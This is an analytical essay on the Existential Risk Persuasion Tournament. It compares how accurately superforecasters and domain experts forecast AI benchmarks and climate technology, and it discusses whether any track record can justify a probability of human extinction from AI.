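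Suppose a tournament asks about 20 unlikely events, each with a true probability of 5%. A perfect forecaster says 5% every time and has an expected Brier score of 0.0475. Someone who always says 0% has an expected score of 0.05, which is barely worse. Someone who always says 15% does worse than both, with an expected score of 0.0575. There is also a 36% chance that none of the 20 events happens, in which case the person who always says 0% gets a perfect score and beats the forecaster who said 5%.

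Losing to the no-change rule doesn't prove that participants expected too much change, because random scatter in their estimates also lowers their scores. Scatter was probably a large part of the problem, since taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

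The no-change rule gives human extinction a probability of zero at every date. It would keep its excellent record until the year extinction happened, so a good score on short-run questions like these is poor evidence of good judgement about extinction.

### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than domain experts. The table gives the probability each group put on the outcome that occurred. The first three rows are standard tests for language models.

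| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treated as a single test, these four results favour the experts by something like 3 to 1. The experts gave each result a probability between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the results were independent. The same advances in language models produced all four, so anyone who expected those advances would have done well on every one.

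The superforecasters caught up with the experts on two questions about climate technology. Both groups were much too optimistic, but the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

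The specialists expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. This fits AI Impacts' suggestion that optimists about a technology are more likely to study it, though a handful of questions can't establish that. It also means the experts' lead on AI may be due as much to general optimism about their field as to knowledge of it.

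Other studies have also found that forecasters underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low, and actual scores on tests such as MATH fell in the far upper tail of their forecasts. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of more recent predictions. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He says his own forecasts were also too slow. However, anyone who scores forecasts after the event can choose which ones to include.

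Forecasters have underestimated some AI trends and overestimated others. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament, which found that participants had underestimated progress on test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

The test results are better evidence about when powerful AI will arrive than about how dangerous it will be. When the XPT's participants assumed AGI by 2070, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was still six times the superforecasters'. Someone could therefore accept that the superforecasters were badly wrong about the pace of AI and still side with them on most of the disagreement about extinction risk. Rapid progress might make AI more dangerous by leaving less time for safety work, but a model's mathematics score can't show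 by how much.

### What the missing correlation means

The Forecasting Research Institute also divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Neither side can therefore claim that the tournament's better forecasters agree with it. The result also weakens an argument for the lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute had found that the participants who best predicted others' views were less worried. If better judgement explained this, participants with good short-run scores should also have been less worried. They weren't, so familiarity with the group seems a more likely explanation.

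But this analysis could easily miss a modest link between skill and risk estimates. Even if all 169 participants had usable scores, chance alone would often produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. The scores are also a noisy measure of skill, since there were only 38 questions and one belief about AI could affect a person's answers to several of them. If skill accounted for 30% of the variation in scores and luck for the rest, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and the logarithm of people's risk estimates would show up as only 0.14, too small to distinguish from chance.

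Even a link that weak would matter, since strict selection for skill can turn it into a sizeable shift in a group's median.

The narrow range of skill among the participants weakens the test further. If skill and risk estimates have a correlation of 0.3 among people in general, the correlation would fall to about 0.16 in a group whose skill varies half as much. Including the educated public would widen the range, but the answer would still be unclear. The public forecast much less accurately than both superforecasters and experts, but their median estimate of extinction risk fell between those of the two groups.

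All of this concerns accuracy over about three years, not decades.

### Can any record validate an extinction forecast?

Some critics think even a much longer record wouldn't help. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that nobody can justify a particular probability of extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, reissued the essay in October 2026, when such figures were back in the news. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had recently put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

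Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to defend a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but there are no past cases similar to extinction from AI. The second is to work from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit from their records of thousands of small impacts, and physics gives a rough size at which an impact would cause a global catastrophe, but nothing comparable exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which a sceptic has reason to trust only if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions.

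They see three obstacles to building such a record. First, forecasting skill may not carry over from one subject to another, so someone who is excellent at predicting elections deserves no special trust when predicting that aliens will land within a year. Second, the outcomes of long-run forecasts come too late. Third, ordinary scores hardly penalise people who exaggerate very small probabilities.

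A thought experiment illustrates the last problem. Forecaster F knows and reports the true probability of every event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and even there by very little. F is clearly better, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident of F outscoring G with a logarithmic score, and around a trillion with a Brier score.

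F and G would be easier to compare if they forecast the same events. In the example they forecast different ones, and luck in the draw of events outweighs the difference between them. On the same questions, their scores would be identical 99% of the time and most of the luck would cancel out. By a rough calculation, about 100,000 questions would then be enough with either score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. A large project on rare events could ask that many. The XPT had 38 resolved questions, few of which can have been much use for this purpose, and a record on lightning deaths or factory accidents would still not show whether the skill extends to AI.

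Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters exaggerate the risk, partly because of scoring. A logarithmic score penalizes under-estimates of rare events so heavily that unsure forecasters have reason to choose a number near the top of their range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% does best by reporting about 5%. But that person isn't exaggerating, because 5% is their correct overall probability. The XPT also didn't score participants on their own extinction forecasts for 2100, so this incentive can't have inflated them.

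If a policymaker must use one group's figures, Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters', because past research found that domain experts forecast less well. The philosopher Carissa Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but she takes the wide spread of estimates as a sign that everyone is "clueless", according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The 2025 scores don't support a preference for superforecasters, since the two groups tied overall and the experts did better on AI.

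### Does policy need an estimate anyway?

Molly Hickman worked on the XPT and later joined the forecasting website Metaculus, so she has a professional stake in the debate. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), she replies that governments can't avoid estimating these risks. To divide money between asteroids, climate change and AI, they have to compare dangers, including some that have no past cases. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but a vaguer one, because people understand such words very differently.

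She adds that changes in a forecast can be informative even if nobody trusts its exact level. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021. The figure was 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. This is a good example of what forecasts can add to the news, but those forecasters could watch troop movements and got an answer within months. A rising estimate of extinction could reflect new evidence or a change of mood, and there would be no outcome to show which it was.

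How precisely a government needs to know the risk of human extinction depends on the policy. Suppose a measure would cut that risk by a tenth, and a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million, ignoring future generations. If the measure costs $10 billion, it is worth the money if the risk is above about 0.00125%. Both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% for extinction from AI are far above that, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the measure costs $10 trillion, the threshold is 1.25%, so it is worth the money on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'.

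Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation because an enormous loss can make even a tiny, unsupported probability seem decisive. They also hold that a government must justify restricting people's freedom on grounds that reasonable people can accept, and that a guess doesn't meet this standard. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to increase the risk.

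A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also make sense if the risk turns out to be high. This is a fair objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on restrictions, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of the risk.

Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk. A forecast of extinction from AI already includes guesses about how governments and companies will respond. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but they would still need to deflect asteroids. A low forecast for AI could similarly depend on precautions that people might skip because the forecast is low.

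### What would count as better evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, and agree that a good record on these is evidence of accuracy on later milestones. Hickman goes further, arguing that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they dismiss the dangers as hype. Her argument counts against a sceptic whose case depends on slow progress, but much less against one who expects powerful AI and thinks people will control it.

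titotal doubts that data on small AI disasters, the approach of Tetlock's Automatic AI Risks Outlook, can reveal much about large ones. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe today's systems instead of the future ones that people fear.

AI forecasters could help measure how well forecasting skill carries over from one type of question to another, because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute, an earlier generation of these systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another, than on ordinary ones. If such a small change in the type of question can weaken skill, going from a three-year forecast to one for 2100 could weaken it much more.

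The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The clearest disagreement is over whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Other questions cover the date of the first advanced AI, US spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and software's share of the US economy. Climate questions on temperature, solar and wind power, hydrogen and carbon capture will test whether experts are still too optimistic about new technology.

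The 2030 questions on disasters will be less useful for comparing the groups, because both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each and gave similar chances of a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute also wants to see whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction. That comparison is more likely to reveal a link because it will use more questions and longer horizons, but the participants will be the same people, with the same narrow range of skill.
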